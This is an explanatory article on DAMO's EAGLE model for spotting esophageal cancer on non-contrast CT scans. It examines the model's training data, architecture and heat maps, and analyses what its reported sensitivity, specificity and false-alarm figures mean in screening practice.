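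Radiotherapy offers some evidence on how well those neighboring structures serve as a guide, because staff must line up each patient with the planning scan before treatment. In *两种自动配准方式对食管癌放疗危及器官受照剂量的影响*, 吴, 殷 and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this in 76 patients with esophageal cancer. Automatic alignment by bone and by the gray levels of soft tissue both gave larger positioning errors than manual alignment in all three directions. These were setup errors for the whole patient, so they don't show how far a deformable method would misplace a tumor. They do suggest that after a program lines up the spine or the soft tissue, a trained person may still need to correct the alignment.

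A misplaced outline harms training less than a wrong diagnosis would, because the patient is still labeled as having cancer and the outline is still close to the tumor. Errors in random directions partly cancel out over many patients, though they leave the network somewhat less precise about where tumors lie. A consistent error is worse because the network would learn it. For example, if patients always held a deeper breath for the contrast scan, the outlines in the lower esophagus could all be off in the same direction.

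### The 6,813 patients

DAMO trained EAGLE on scans from 6,813 patients at two medical centers in China, according to Gefen. That is more than ten times as many patients as Lin and colleagues used for the Shanghai model, and about twice as many as DAMO used for PANDA. Cao and colleagues trained PANDA on different fractions of its training data and found that more data improved performance on every task, with the largest gains on the hardest ones. Early esophageal cancer is hard to detect, so the larger training set probably explains part of EAGLE's advantage over earlier models.

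A training set for screening also has to include many people without cancer. *Esophageal Tumor Segmentation in CT Images using Dilated Dense Attention Unet (DDAUnet)* (2020) trained and tested a network on scans of 288 people, all of whom had esophageal cancer. That is reasonable for outlining a known tumor, but most people in a screening program have no tumor. *Liver Tumor Screening and Diagnosis in CT with Pixel-Lesion-Patient Network* (2023) warns that a model trained only on tumor patients may raise false alarms when used on the variety of healthy scans.

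Scans labeled healthy need checking too, because an undiagnosed tumor in one teaches the network to ignore tumors. For PANDA, the team counted people as normal only after two years of follow-up. *阿里达摩院发布食管癌AI模型DAMO EAGLE* (申 and 澎湃新闻, 2026) does not give EAGLE's rule for counting people as normal, or how many of its training patients had cancer.

Both centers are in China, so the training set very likely contained few adenocarcinomas, as the Shanghai test set did. A network can recognize some features of adenocarcinoma after training on few cases, because it thickens the esophageal wall as squamous cell carcinoma does. But EAGLE would have trained on few tumors close to the stomach.

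The team kept refining the model after its first version. In early 2024, a large retrospective study of ordinary hospital scans found a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 98%, according to 申. 澎湃新闻 reports a specificity of 99.2% after large-scale refinement on real-world data. If both figures applied to the same kind of patients, false alarms would have fallen from about 20 to 8 per 1,000 people without cancer. Developers often reduce false alarms by adding them to the training data as examples of harmless findings, though neither outlet describes what DAMO did. A team that trains on scans in this way can no longer use them as an independent test.

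### Making low-dose scans out of ordinary ones

Health checks for lung nodules mostly use low-dose CT, so EAGLE has to work on grainy images. The team could not collect enough low-dose scans of people with esophageal cancer because hospitals scan patients at the regular dose once they have a suspicious finding, Guo Guangyu told 申.

This shortage could also have misled the network. If nearly all the grainy scans in training came from healthy people at checkups and nearly all the clear ones from cancer patients, the network could score well by treating grain as a sign of health. It would then miss esophageal cancers in people being screened for lung cancer.

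DAMO addressed this with what 申 calls a "virtual CT machine", a program that converts a regular-dose scan into the image a lower dose would have produced. The same tumor, with the same outline, can then appear in training at both doses, so the noise no longer indicates who has cancer.

The physics behind such a program is fairly simple. X-rays consist of photons, and tissue removes some of them from the beam. If N₀ photons set out along a ray, the number that reach the detector is on average:

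N = N₀ × exp(−total attenuation along the ray)

The total attenuation is the sum of μ times the distance traveled through each tissue. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N varies by about √N from one measurement to the next. The noise relative to the count is about 1/√N, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles it.

This problem is much worse in some parts of the chest than in others. The values in the table are for one million photons entering the body along each ray at full dose, with the body treated as water (μ of about 0.2 per centimeter).

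| Path through the body | Photons detected, full dose | Noise, full dose | Photons detected, quarter dose | Noise, quarter dose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 cm | 18,300 | 0.7% | 4,600 | 1.5% |
| 40 cm | 335 | 5.5% | 84 | 10.9% |

The longer path resembles a ray that crosses the body from shoulder to shoulder. So few photons get through it that the measurement is noisier at full dose than the shorter path's is at a quarter of the dose. The upper esophagus lies between the shoulders, so a low-dose scan shows it less clearly than the part between the lungs.

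The paper doesn't explain how DAMO's virtual machine works, but a typical simulator follows these formulas. It calculates the attenuation along each ray through the regular scan, lowers N₀, adds random noise of the right size and reconstructs an image from the result. The program has to account for the noise already in the original scan. The scanner calculates attenuation as ln(N₀/N), and the variance of that value is about 1/N. At a quarter of the dose, the variance should be 4/N, so the program adds noise with a variance of 3/N.

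Simulated low-dose scans still differ from real ones. Real detectors add electronic noise, which matters most when few photons reach them. Many scanners also change the strength of the beam as they move along the body, and each manufacturer cleans up low-dose images with its own software. Any of these differences could make a network trained on simulated noise less accurate, so DAMO needed to check the result separately. 申 reports a sensitivity of 88.4% for the low-dose version, slightly below that for regular scans.

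### From the whole chest to the esophagus

Before EAGLE can analyze a chest scan, the hospital's software has to send it the right images. One examination often produces several sets, with different slice thicknesses or with and without dye, and their labels can be wrong. The 2021 liver-cancer project handled this by using a program to identify each set from its images, comparing the result with the text label, and checking any disagreement by hand. A hospital that runs EAGLE on its daily scans will need a similar routine.

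EAGLE works in two stages, which 澎湃新闻 sums up as "locate first, diagnose second". A segmentation network first marks the esophagus and excludes the structures around it. EAGLE then analyzes the esophagus closely for signs of cancer.

The first stage narrows the search by cropping the scan to a box around the esophagus. For example, a scan that covers 35 by 35 by 30 centimeters has a volume of about 37,000 cubic centimeters, while a box of 8 by 8 by 25 centimeters has a volume of 1,600. A tumor of one cubic centimeter would therefore make up one part in 1,600 of the box, compared with one part in 37,000 of the full scan. Cropping also removes most of the lungs, ribs and heart, any of which could set off a false alarm, and lets the computer process the remaining voxels in full detail without running out of memory.

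Developers can also use an organ's outline after the search instead of before it. The liver-cancer program searched a wider region for tumors and then discarded any suspicious box that overlapped the liver by less than 30%. This removes false alarms outside the organ but doesn't make the search easier.

Because EAGLE works in two stages, an error in the first carries over to the second. If the segmentation network misses a few centimeters of the esophagus, the second network can't detect a tumor there. A tumor could itself cause such an error, since it can make the esophagus look unlike the healthy examples. Small errors should matter less for EAGLE than for the Shanghai model, which measured wall thickness from the outline itself. EAGLE analyzes the image within the outlined region and can use texture and density as well as thickness, so a slightly wide outline would do little harm.

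### A forerunner from 2022

Press reports describe EAGLE's stages but not the layout of its networks. *Effective Opportunistic Esophageal Cancer Screening Using Noncontrast CT Imaging* describes an earlier model that gives some idea of how such a system can work. It appeared at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, in 2022, the year DAMO began the EAGLE project. The paper's first author was Yao Jiawen, the DAMO specialist now speaking for EAGLE. The author list also includes a Jian Zhou, and a radiologist of that name at Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center has commented on EAGLE.

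Yao and colleagues built on nnU-Net, the segmentation network that Lin and colleagues later used to outline the esophagus. The network has two halves. The first half passes the image through layers of small filters and repeatedly shrinks it, so that each point in the result summarizes a larger area. The second half enlarges it again in steps, each time adding back the detail from the matching layer of the first half. The network then outputs a probability of each class for every voxel.

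Training adjusts the filters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. nnU-Net normally adds two losses together, one of which is cross-entropy. For a voxel in a tumor, cross-entropy equals −ln p, where p is the tumor probability the network gives that voxel. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Cross-entropy alone works poorly when the tumor is tiny. In a cropped box where one voxel in 1,600 belongs to the tumor, a network that marks nothing is right about 99.94% of the voxels. The second loss corrects for this by measuring the overlap:

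Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ pᵢgᵢ / (Σ pᵢ + Σ gᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the network's tumor probability for voxel i, and gᵢ is 1 if the doctors' outline includes that voxel and 0 if it doesn't. If a scan contains a tumor and the network marks nothing, the Dice loss is 1, the worst possible value. Any error in the transferred outlines enters the training through gᵢ.

The forerunner's main addition was position-sensitive self-attention. An ordinary filter covers only a few neighboring voxels at a time, but whether a wall is suspiciously thick depends partly on how thick it is elsewhere in the same person. The Shanghai model handled this with a hand-made rule about variation along the esophagus. Self-attention lets the network learn such comparisons from the data. For each place o in the image, it calculates how much weight to give to every other place p:

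weight(o, p) ∝ exp(q_o·k_p + q_o·r_(p−o) + k_p·s_(p−o))

The vectors q and k describe the image content at the two places, and r and s depend only on the distance and direction between the places. The first product is large when the contents match in a way that proved useful in training, and the other two make the weights depend on distance too. The network then uses these weights to combine information from all places. Huiyu Wang and colleagues published this form in 2020 for ordinary photographs, and Yao and colleagues cite their work.

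The model sorted the 180 test patients into cancer, benign tumor and normal. It beat the average of the four doctors by 17 percentage points for cancer, 31 for benign tumors and 14 for normal cases. The largest gain was on benign tumors, which were a common cause of false alarms in the Changchun study.

EAGLE's design can't be inferred from this paper, because the field had four years to advance and DAMO has used more than one architecture. *Cluster-Induced Mask Transformers for Effective Opportunistic Gastric Cancer Screening* (2023) describes DAMO's stomach-cancer model, a network that stores typical tumor textures and shapes as a set of learned clusters and compares each scan with them. It reached 85.0% sensitivity and 92.6% specificity on 100 patients with cancer and 148 people without.

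### A probability, an outline and a heat map

For the patient with the cough, EAGLE's second stage produces a probability of a malignant lesion, an outline of the suspicious area, and a heat map of the parts of the scan that contributed to the decision.

One network can produce both the probability and the outline. In PANDA, Cao and colleagues took the intermediate results of a segmentation network at several levels of detail, condensed each into a short list of numbers and fed these to a small classifier. They scored each patient in the training data with a version of the model that had not trained on that patient. At a specificity of 99%, the combined network found 95.2% of the lesions, against 90.3% for plain nnU-Net. A faint change spread over many voxels may be too weak for any single voxel to be marked but still add up to a clear signal for the patient as a whole.

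The probability score depends on how common cancer was among the training patients, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a person has a 90% chance of cancer. Suppose that half of the training patients had cancer, and that 90% of those who scored 0.9 had it, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a population where one person in 1,000 has the disease, the odds before the scan are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. Developers can rescale the scores for a new population, and a doctor who reads a score needs to know whether they have done so.

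The outline is easier to check. The network was trained to match doctors' outlines, so researchers can measure how closely its outlines match theirs on new patients. A radiologist can also compare the outline with the scan, and an endoscopist can use it to decide where to look most carefully.

A heat map has no correct answer of this kind to match. The usual way to make one is Grad-CAM, which Cao and colleagues used for PANDA. Takeuchi and colleagues used it for an earlier model that detected esophageal cancer on CT, according to the review *Future prospects of deep learning in esophageal cancer diagnosis*. EAGLE may use the same method or a related one. Inside the network, each filter produces a map A_k showing where in the scan it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much the cancer score s would rise if that map became slightly stronger, averages this over all positions to get a weight a_k,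 and adds up the weighted maps:

a_k = average of ∂s/∂A_k over all positions

heat = max(0, Σ a_k A_k)

Bright areas show where the network found patterns that raised the score, which helps radiologists catch some errors. For example, a radiologist has good reason to distrust a high score if the bright area lies over the aorta or at the edge of the image.

The heat map shows where the network responded but not why, so 澎湃新闻 is only partly right that it makes the basis for the judgment visible. A bright patch on the esophageal wall looks the same whether the network responded to a tumor, inflammation or a temporary fold. The patch's edges also don't match the tumor's edges, because the network's internal maps are much coarser than the scan. A dark area doesn't prove that the tissue is healthy, because the map doesn't show tumors that the network failed to recognize.

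申's article reproduces images of a T1 cancer, with the plain scan, the doctors' outline, EAGLE's outline and the heat map side by side. The example shows that the system can locate a shallow tumor, but teams choose such examples because they turned out well. A radiologist would learn more about how far to trust the maps from a set that included false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold

Wang Qifeng told 申 that users can adjust EAGLE's threshold to suit the setting. To screen people at high risk, the team runs EAGLE in a high-sensitivity mode and gives those who test positive priority for an endoscopy. For routine hospital scans, where very few patients have esophageal cancer, a stricter threshold reduces unnecessary follow-up checks.

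One threshold can't serve both purposes well. In a hypothetical example, a low threshold finds 95% of cancers and flags 10% of people without cancer, while a high threshold finds 88% and flags 1%.

| Group | Threshold | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 people at high risk, 20 with cancer | Low | 19 | 98 |
| 1,000 people at high risk, 20 with cancer | High | about 18 | about 10 |
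| 100,000 routine scans, 100 with cancer | Low | 95 | 9,990 |
| 100,000 routine scans, 100 with cancer | High | 88 | 999 |

In the high-risk group, the low threshold finds one or two more cancers but adds about 88 false alarms. That may be acceptable if all 1,000 people would otherwise have needed an endoscopy. On the routine scans, it finds seven more cancers but adds nearly 9,000 false alarms, and none of these patients had come to the hospital to have their esophagus examined.

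Researchers have to choose the threshold before they test the system. If they try many thresholds on their test patients and report the best one, the reported result will be better than the system's performance on the next group of patients. For PANDA, Cao and colleagues used only the training data to set the detection stage's threshold for a specificity of 99%. A hospital that changes the threshold later can't rely on the published sensitivity and specificity.

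## What the 90 percent figure measures

EAGLE found 90% of the esophageal cancers in its external validation, a test on about 11,500 patients from eight medical centers that had supplied none of its training data. Gefen reports that its specificity in that test was 98.5%. The full evaluation covered over 80,000 people at 12 centers in China, Australia and the Czech Republic, and EAGLE's results in some of the other groups were quite different. The table combines Gefen's figures with those from 申.

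| Group tested | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 people without cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| External validation (about 11,500 patients, eight centers) | 90% | 98.5% | 150 |
| Routine hospital use, after further refinement | – | 99.2% | 80 |
| Patients with precancerous lesions | 52.5% | – | – |
| Low-dose version | 88.4% | – | – |
| 10,959 check-up clients without symptoms | – | 99.94% | 6 |
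| First large retrospective run, early 2024 | about 85% | about 98% | about 200 |

A dash means no separate figure was reported. Some gaps are unavoidable. If everyone in a group has a precancerous lesion, the group has no healthy people for calculating specificity. If one person in 1,000 has esophageal cancer, 10,959 check-up clients would include only about 11 cases, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

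### Which specificity goes with the 90%

凤凰网 reports a specificity of 99.2% alongside the 90% figure, while Gefen reports 98.5%. The higher specificity nearly halves the number of false alarms. Both figures are probably correct. According to 申, the 99.2% was measured in clinical settings after the team had refined the model on real-world data, so it seems to describe a later version of the model and different patients.

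A model's sensitivity and specificity can be read as a pair only if both come from the same version at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could quote the sensitivity at a low threshold and the specificity at a high one, a combination no hospital could achieve when using the model.

This rough calculation assumes that the scores of people with cancer and people without it follow bell curves of equal width. With a specificity of 98.5%, the threshold is 2.17 standard deviations above the average score for people without cancer. With a sensitivity of 90%, it is 1.28 standard deviations below the average score for people with cancer. The two averages are therefore 3.45 standard deviations apart. If DAMO had reached a higher specificity only by raising the threshold, its sensitivity would have fallen as follows.

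| Specificity | Threshold above healthy average | Threshold below cancer average | Sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.5% | 2.17 | 1.28 | 90% |
| 99.2% | 2.41 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 99.94% | 3.24 | 0.21 | 58% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and DAMO had other ways to improve specificity. Further training, for example, can move the two curves apart, which reduces false alarms without missing more cancers. The version with 99.2% specificity may well still find about 90% of cancers, but its sensitivity has to be measured separately.

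The 99.94% figure is probably so high largely because of who was tested. People having check-ups without symptoms rarely have a badly inflamed esophagus, swollen veins or a benign tumor, all of which can look like cancer on a scan. These conditions are more common in hospital patients, so the same model at the same threshold will raise more false alarms among them.

The check-up result corresponds to seven false alarms among 10,959 people. Chance noticeably affects a count this small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about three to 14. Even 14 would be very low for a test of this kind.

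Specificity is also EAGLE's biggest difference from its predecessors. The Shanghai model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2024 also found 90% of cancers, but it wrongly flagged 12 of every 100 healthy people. EAGLE's external validation implies 1.5 per 100, an eighth as many. The two teams tested different patients, so the ratio is approximate, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

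### How many cancers the figure rests on

The 80,000 people in the full evaluation make the 90% sound more certain than it is. The external validation included only about one in seven of them, and only the patients with cancer count toward sensitivity. 申 and 凤凰网 do not give their number. The uncertainty depends heavily on it:

| Patients with cancer in the test | 95% confidence interval for a result of 90% |
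|---:|---:|
| 100 | 83–94% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% |
| 3,000 | 89–91% |

The specificity is less uncertain. If 10,000 of the 11,500 patients had no cancer, the interval around 98.5% would run from about 98.3% to 98.7%.

These intervals account only for chance. They apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the test, and a larger test does not ensure that they do. A test of 3,000 patients whose tumors were large enough to cause symptoms could measure very precisely how well EAGLE finds large tumors, but not how well it finds smaller ones.

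A patient with cancer could also count as a success by luck, if EAGLE missed the tumor but flagged a harmless fold. At a specificity of 98.5%, EAGLE flags about 1.5% of people without cancer. If it made false alarms at the same rate among the roughly 10% of cancer patients whose tumors it missed, lucky hits would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the result. They would add much more in a model with many false alarms.

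### How the mix of tumors changes the result

The 90% also depends on the share of early tumors in the test, just as the Shanghai model's result did. Suppose a model finds 60% of early tumors and 97.5% of later ones. In a test where 20% of the tumors are early, the early group contributes 12 percentage points and the later group 78, which gives 90% overall. The same model can produce very different headline figures:

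| Share of early tumors | Overall sensitivity |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 94% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 33% | 85% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 68% |

EAGLE's sensitivity rose from about 85% in early 2024 to 90% in the external validation. DAMO probably improved the model, but in this invented example, reducing the share of early tumors from a third to a fifth produces the same increase. The team would have to run both versions on the same scans to separate the two explanations.

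申 gives no sensitivity by stage apart from the 52.5% for precancerous lesions, and none for squamous cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma separately. The overall figure still sets some limits. EAGLE can't have found more than 100% of the later tumors. If w is the share of early tumors in the test, its sensitivity for them must therefore be at least:

(90% − (1 − w)) / w

About 70% of Chinese patients already have intermediate or advanced disease at diagnosis. If the external validation had the same mix, early cancers would make up 30% of its cases (w = 30%), and EAGLE's sensitivity for them would be at least 67%. It presumably found early cancers less often than later ones, so its sensitivity for them would be below 90%. Even the lower limit would be a very good result for tumors that specialists thought almost impossible to see. But if only 10% of the tumors were early, the lower limit would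 be zero, and readers could infer almost nothing about early cancers from the overall figure.

The mix of tumors also changes once screening starts. The first round finds tumors that have been growing unnoticed for years, some already large. A second round a year or two later finds mostly tumors that have appeared or grown since, more of which are small. Sensitivity would tend to fall from one round to the next, even with the same software and scanners.

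### Half of the precancerous lesions

EAGLE's sensitivity for precancerous lesions was 52.5%, so it missed nearly half of them. Flagging people at random would find 1.5% of lesions at a specificity of 98.5%. If the 52.5% and 98.5% figures come from the same threshold, EAGLE flagged people with a precancerous lesion 35 times as often as people without one.

That is surprising for a lesion confined to the epithelium, which is thinner than a single voxel. EAGLE may be detecting a change around the lesion, such as a slightly stiffer or more swollen wall. The patients may also have had unusually extensive lesions, because doctors are more likely to find and treat those. In that case, EAGLE would miss more of the small patches that screening is supposed to find.

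The 90% detection rate for cancers and the 52.5% rate for precancerous lesions should be reported separately. In a test with 1,000 cancers and 100 precancerous lesions, the combined rate would be about 87%, which would not describe either group well.

Repeated scans could help somewhat, but less than they would if each scan had an independent 52.5% chance of revealing the lesion. In that case, two scans would find 1 − 0.475², or about 77%, of lesions, and three would find 89%. But a flat lesion that leaves the wall unchanged will probably be just as hard to see next year unless it grows. A second scan helps most when the first one failed for a temporary reason, such as an awkward fold or a swallow at the wrong moment.

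A negative result can't replace an endoscopy for someone at high risk, because it lowers the chance of a precancerous lesion by only about half. If 2% of a high-risk group have such a lesion, about 1% of those EAGLE doesn't flag still have one.

### The slightly lower figure for low-dose scans

凤凰网 reports that EAGLE performed no worse on low-dose CT. 申 gives a sensitivity of 88.4% and describes it as basically the same as at the regular dose. The 1.6-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. If the team had tested each dose on a separate group of 500 patients with cancer, random variation alone could produce a gap of almost four points in either direction. By the same calculation, the true sensitivity could be about five points lower at the low dose.

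The interpretation of the low-dose results depends on whether the test scans were real or simulated. DAMO built its simulator because it had trouble collecting real low-dose scans from people with esophageal cancer. If it also simulated the test scans, it could test EAGLE on each tumor at both doses, and any difference in the results would come from the added noise. But such a test can't show how well EAGLE works with the image processing in each manufacturer's low-dose scans.

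Real low-dose scans would settle that, but the people who have them are mostly at a checkup and feel well, so any esophageal cancer they have is likely to be small. EAGLE could find fewer cancers in this group even if the grain had no effect on it. To measure the effect of the dose, the team would have to compare tumors of the same depth.

### Cancers that nobody looked for

If only the people the AI flags have an endoscopy, most of the cancers it misses go undiagnosed, so the measured sensitivity is too high. This error, called verification bias, can be large.

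Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have esophageal cancer. The system flags 70 of the 100, and endoscopy confirms them all. Of the 30 people it misses, only eight receive a diagnosis before the study ends. The researchers therefore know of 78 cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 70/78, or about 90%, when the true sensitivity is 70/100, or 70%.

In general, if S is the true sensitivity and v is the share of missed cancers that come to light:

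apparent sensitivity = S / (S + (1 − S) × v)

Less thorough checking for missed cancers makes sensitivity look higher. If the true sensitivity is 70%, the apparent sensitivity is 82% when half of the missed cancers are found and 96% when only one in ten is found.

The bias takes a milder form in a retrospective study, such as EAGLE's run in early 2024. Doctors had decided who would receive an endoscopy before EAGLE read the scans, so its results could not influence that decision. But large tumors cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, while small ones, which are the hardest for EAGLE to find, can go unnoticed. The study counts an undiagnosed tumor as a correct negative if EAGLE misses it and as a false alarm if EAGLE finds it. Sensitivity therefore comes out somewhat too high and specificity slightly too low.

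Researchers could avoid the problem by giving everyone an endoscopy, but that is expensive and many people would refuse. A cheaper method is to examine a random sample of the unflagged people and scale up the result. In the example above, suppose the system also raised about 150 false alarms, leaving roughly 9,780 people unflagged. Examining one in ten of them would, on average, find three of the 30 missed cancers, and multiplying by ten gives the right total.

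This estimate is imprecise, though, because it is scaled up from only three cancers. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the whole group could have anywhere from six to 88 missed cancers. Even after nearly 1,000 endoscopies, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 92%. Sampling works better in high-incidence areas, where each endoscopy is more likely to find a cancer.

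Most studies rely on follow-up to determine who was free of cancer. *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* used 519 chest X-rays from 294 people in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study. People counted as free of lung cancer if they did not develop it during the trial. A team can do something similar for esophageal cancer by checking hospital records and cancer registries for later diagnoses.

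The length of follow-up is a compromise. If it is too short, the study misses slow-growing tumors, but if it is too long, cancers that did not exist at the time of the scan are counted as missed by it. Once a tumor makes swallowing difficult, it is usually diagnosed within months, but it may have been growing without symptoms for much longer. Wang Qifeng's pneumonia patients had a thickened esophageal wall two years before they arrived unable to eat. A study with one year of follow-up would have counted them as healthy and a warning from EAGLE as a false positive.

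Follow-up is far less useful for precancerous lesions. Most take years to become invasive cancer, if they ever do, so most missed lesions would still have caused no symptoms after two years. Only endoscopy can show how many were missed, so the 52.5% applies to people whose lesions an endoscopist had found. EAGLE may detect a smaller share of all people with such lesions.

申 reports that in EAGLE's prospective hospital test, doctors advised 16 of the flagged patients to have an endoscopy, but only three did. Nobody knows for certain how many of the other 13 had cancer, although follow-up may eventually provide part of the answer.

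### Radiologists with and without EAGLE

Gefen reports "a jump in radiologists' accuracy". 申 and 凤凰网 do not describe the comparison behind this claim, and figures for its design and results were not available.

A test of COCA, DAMO's bowel-cancer model, shows how such a study can work. Ten radiologists with varying experience read non-contrast scans first without the model and then with it, according to AJMC (2026), a health-care news site. Comparing the two readings shows how each radiologist's judgment changes with the software, but part of any improvement may come from looking at the scan twice, since everyone uses the software second. In a stronger design, half of the radiologists start with the software and half without it.

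A break between the readings helps radiologists forget individual scans. Lin and colleagues waited three months, while the eight radiologists in *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* waited four weeks. The software in that X-ray study improved the sensitivity of the three radiologists still in training.

A closer precedent is the study of GRAPE, DAMO's stomach-cancer model, in which thirteen radiologists read 297 non-contrast scans and then read them again with GRAPE's help at least a month later. With its help, their sensitivity rose by an average of 6.6% and their specificity by 13.3%. GRAPE alone was still more accurate than the radiologists using it, so they must sometimes have rejected a correct result. The sensitivity of EAGLE alone is therefore a poor guide to how many cancers a hospital will find with it, because a radiologist decides which warnings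 to pursue.

The size of an improvement also depends on which radiologists are included. The Shanghai model did better than two junior radiologists but worse than a senior one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the junior readers lacked systematic training in recognizing esophageal cancer on non-contrast scans, whereas the model was trained on cases confirmed by pathology. If so, better training for radiologists could provide some of the same benefit as the software, although hospitals in high-incidence areas may find software easier to obtain than experienced teachers.

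Accuracy, strictly the share of all results that are correct, can also be misleading. Where 1% of people have cancer, a radiologist who calls every scan normal is 99% accurate but finds no cancers. Reader studies avoid this problem by including many scans that show cancer. If half the scans show cancer, increasing the share of cancers found by 20 percentage points raises accuracy by 10 points, provided the number of false alarms stays the same.

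Radiologists in a study with so many cancers know that many of the scans will be abnormal, and they may search the esophagus more carefully than they would when checking for pneumonia. That would make their unaided results better than in daily practice, so the study may underestimate how much software can help. It may also overestimate the benefit, because warnings are usually correct in the study but will often be false in a hospital. After dozens of false alarms, a busy radiologist may start to dismiss even correct warnings.

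### Adenocarcinoma and patients outside China

The Czech and Australian centers make EAGLE's evaluation broader than those of the earlier models from Changchun and Shanghai, which used only patients from China. Adenocarcinoma accounts for a larger share of esophageal cancers in the Czech Republic and Australia than in China. The paper does not give results by country, so it is unclear how much these centers contributed to the 90 percent figure.

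A model can have high overall sensitivity and still detect a rare cancer type very poorly. If 2% of the cancers in a test are adenocarcinomas, as in the Shanghai study, a model could miss all of them and reach 90% overall by finding 91.8% of the squamous cell carcinomas. In a country where 70% of cases are adenocarcinomas, the same model's overall sensitivity would be only about 77%, even if it found 70% of the adenocarcinomas.

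Adenocarcinoma is probably hard to detect because of its position next to the stomach rather than its appearance. The esophageal wall is naturally thicker there, and breathing moves the esophagus more.

Earlier results by tumor position offer little guidance. In Sui and colleagues' set of overlooked cancers, their model found two of five tumors in the upper esophagus, 25 of 35 (71%) in the middle and nine of 12 (75%) in the lower part. They conclude that the model did best in the middle, though its detection rate was slightly higher in the lower part. Twelve lower tumors are too few to rank the two reliably.

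Body size could matter as well, since obesity raises the risk of adenocarcinoma. An extra 5 centimeters of tissue that absorbs X-rays like water reduces the number of photons reaching the detector to about 37% and increases the noise by about 65%. Modern scanners compensate by strengthening the beam, though not always completely. But extra fat also separates the esophagus from the aorta and the heart, which makes its outline clearer. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

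False alarms may also be more common. People with chronic reflux often have an inflamed esophagus or a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach slips above the diaphragm and can look like a thick mass. A specificity measured mainly on Chinese patients may therefore be higher than a British or Dutch hospital would get.

The 52.5% figure for precancerous lesions is the least applicable to adenocarcinoma. It describes high-grade intraepithelial neoplasia, whereas adenocarcinoma usually develops from Barrett esophagus, which often causes no thickening visible on CT. Detection programs for Barrett esophagus use cell or tissue samples instead. Microsoft Research's *Scaling early detection of esophageal cancer with AI* describes models, built with the company Cyted, that help pathologists look for Barrett esophagus. The models matched the diagnostic performance of the existing manual process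 and could reduce pathologists' workload by up to 63%.

A hospital outside China could fairly easily check EAGLE's sensitivity for adenocarcinoma by running the system, with the threshold fixed in advance, on stored non-contrast scans of patients it had already diagnosed. It would count tumors next to the stomach separately. Twenty patients would be too few, since detecting cancer in 18 of them would give a confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. With 200 patients, a result of 90% would have an interval from about 85% to 93%. To measure false alarms, the hospital would also need several thousand scans of people without cancer, which most large hospitals already have.

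## False alarms and what happens after a positive result

Most people EAGLE flags on a routine scan probably don't have esophageal cancer, even though its false-alarm rate is low. A warning leads to a diagnosis only if a doctor follows it up and the patient agrees to an endoscopy. In EAGLE's prospective hospital test, only three patients went on to have an endoscopy.

### 100,000 scans

Suppose a group of hospitals runs EAGLE on 100,000 routine chest scans, and 100 of the people scanned have an undiagnosed esophageal cancer. At the 90% sensitivity that Gefen reports, the system finds 90 of the cancers. At a specificity of 98.5%, it also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 99,900 people without cancer, or about 1,500. The positive predictive value is then:

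PPV = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.015 × 0.999) ≈ 0.057

About 6% of the flagged people have cancer, or one in 18. The other figures reported for EAGLE give quite different answers.

| Figures used | Cancers found | False alarms | Flagged people who have cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| External validation (90% and 98.5%) | 90 | about 1,500 | 6% |
| Refined version (90% and 99.2%) | 90 | about 800 | 10% |
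| Check-ups (88.4% and 99.94%) | 88 | about 60 | 60% |

The result for the refined version assumes its sensitivity stayed at 90%. The check-up result is the least certain because its specificity was estimated from only seven false alarms. Allowing for chance in that count, the share of flagged people who have cancer could be from about 40% to 77%.

A second formula separates the effect of the system from the effect of the people it examines:

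false alarms per cancer found = [(1 − specificity) / sensitivity] × [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

The number of false alarms per cancer found depends on the system and on how common the cancer is. If 100 in 100,000 people have the cancer, there are 999 people without it for each person with it, which gives about 17 false alarms per cancer found at 98.5% specificity and about 9 at 99.2%. If the cancer were ten times as common, there would be roughly a tenth as many.

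One hundred cancers is probably a generous assumption for an ordinary hospital. China has about 14 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If a tumor were visible on CT for two years before diagnosis, about 30 people in 100,000 would have one at any given time. The rate among hospital patients should be higher because they are older than the general population. But *Determinants of participation and detection rate of upper gastrointestinal cancer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports only eight esophageal cancers in 7,996 endoscopies, or 100 per 100,000, from a screening program in three cities in Henan. Everyone examined had already been classed as high-risk by a questionnaire.

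With 30 cancers instead of 100, the share of flagged people who have cancer falls to about 2% using the external validation figures, 3% using the refined version's figures and 31% using the check-up figures.

A negative result is reassuring mainly because the disease is rare. In the original example, EAGLE leaves about 98,400 people unflagged, and ten of them have cancer. That is about one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan.

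### The same test in a high-risk region

In a 2017 and 2018 screening study, 44,857 people aged 40 to 69 in high-risk parts of Hebei, Henan, Shandong, Shanxi and Gansu had endoscopies. These found 116 invasive squamous cell carcinomas and 321 precancerous lesions, according to *Risk factors for esophageal squamous cell carcinoma and its histological precursor lesions*. That is about 259 cancers and 716 precancerous lesions per 100,000 people screened.

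EAGLE detects cancers and precancerous lesions at different rates, so the calculation has to treat them separately. If it detected 90% of cancers and 52.5% of precancerous lesions, it would find 233 cancers and miss 26, and it would find 376 precancerous lesions and miss 340. At 98.5% specificity, it would also raise about 1,485 false alarms. About 29% of the people it flagged would then have cancer or a precancerous lesion, and 11% would have cancer.

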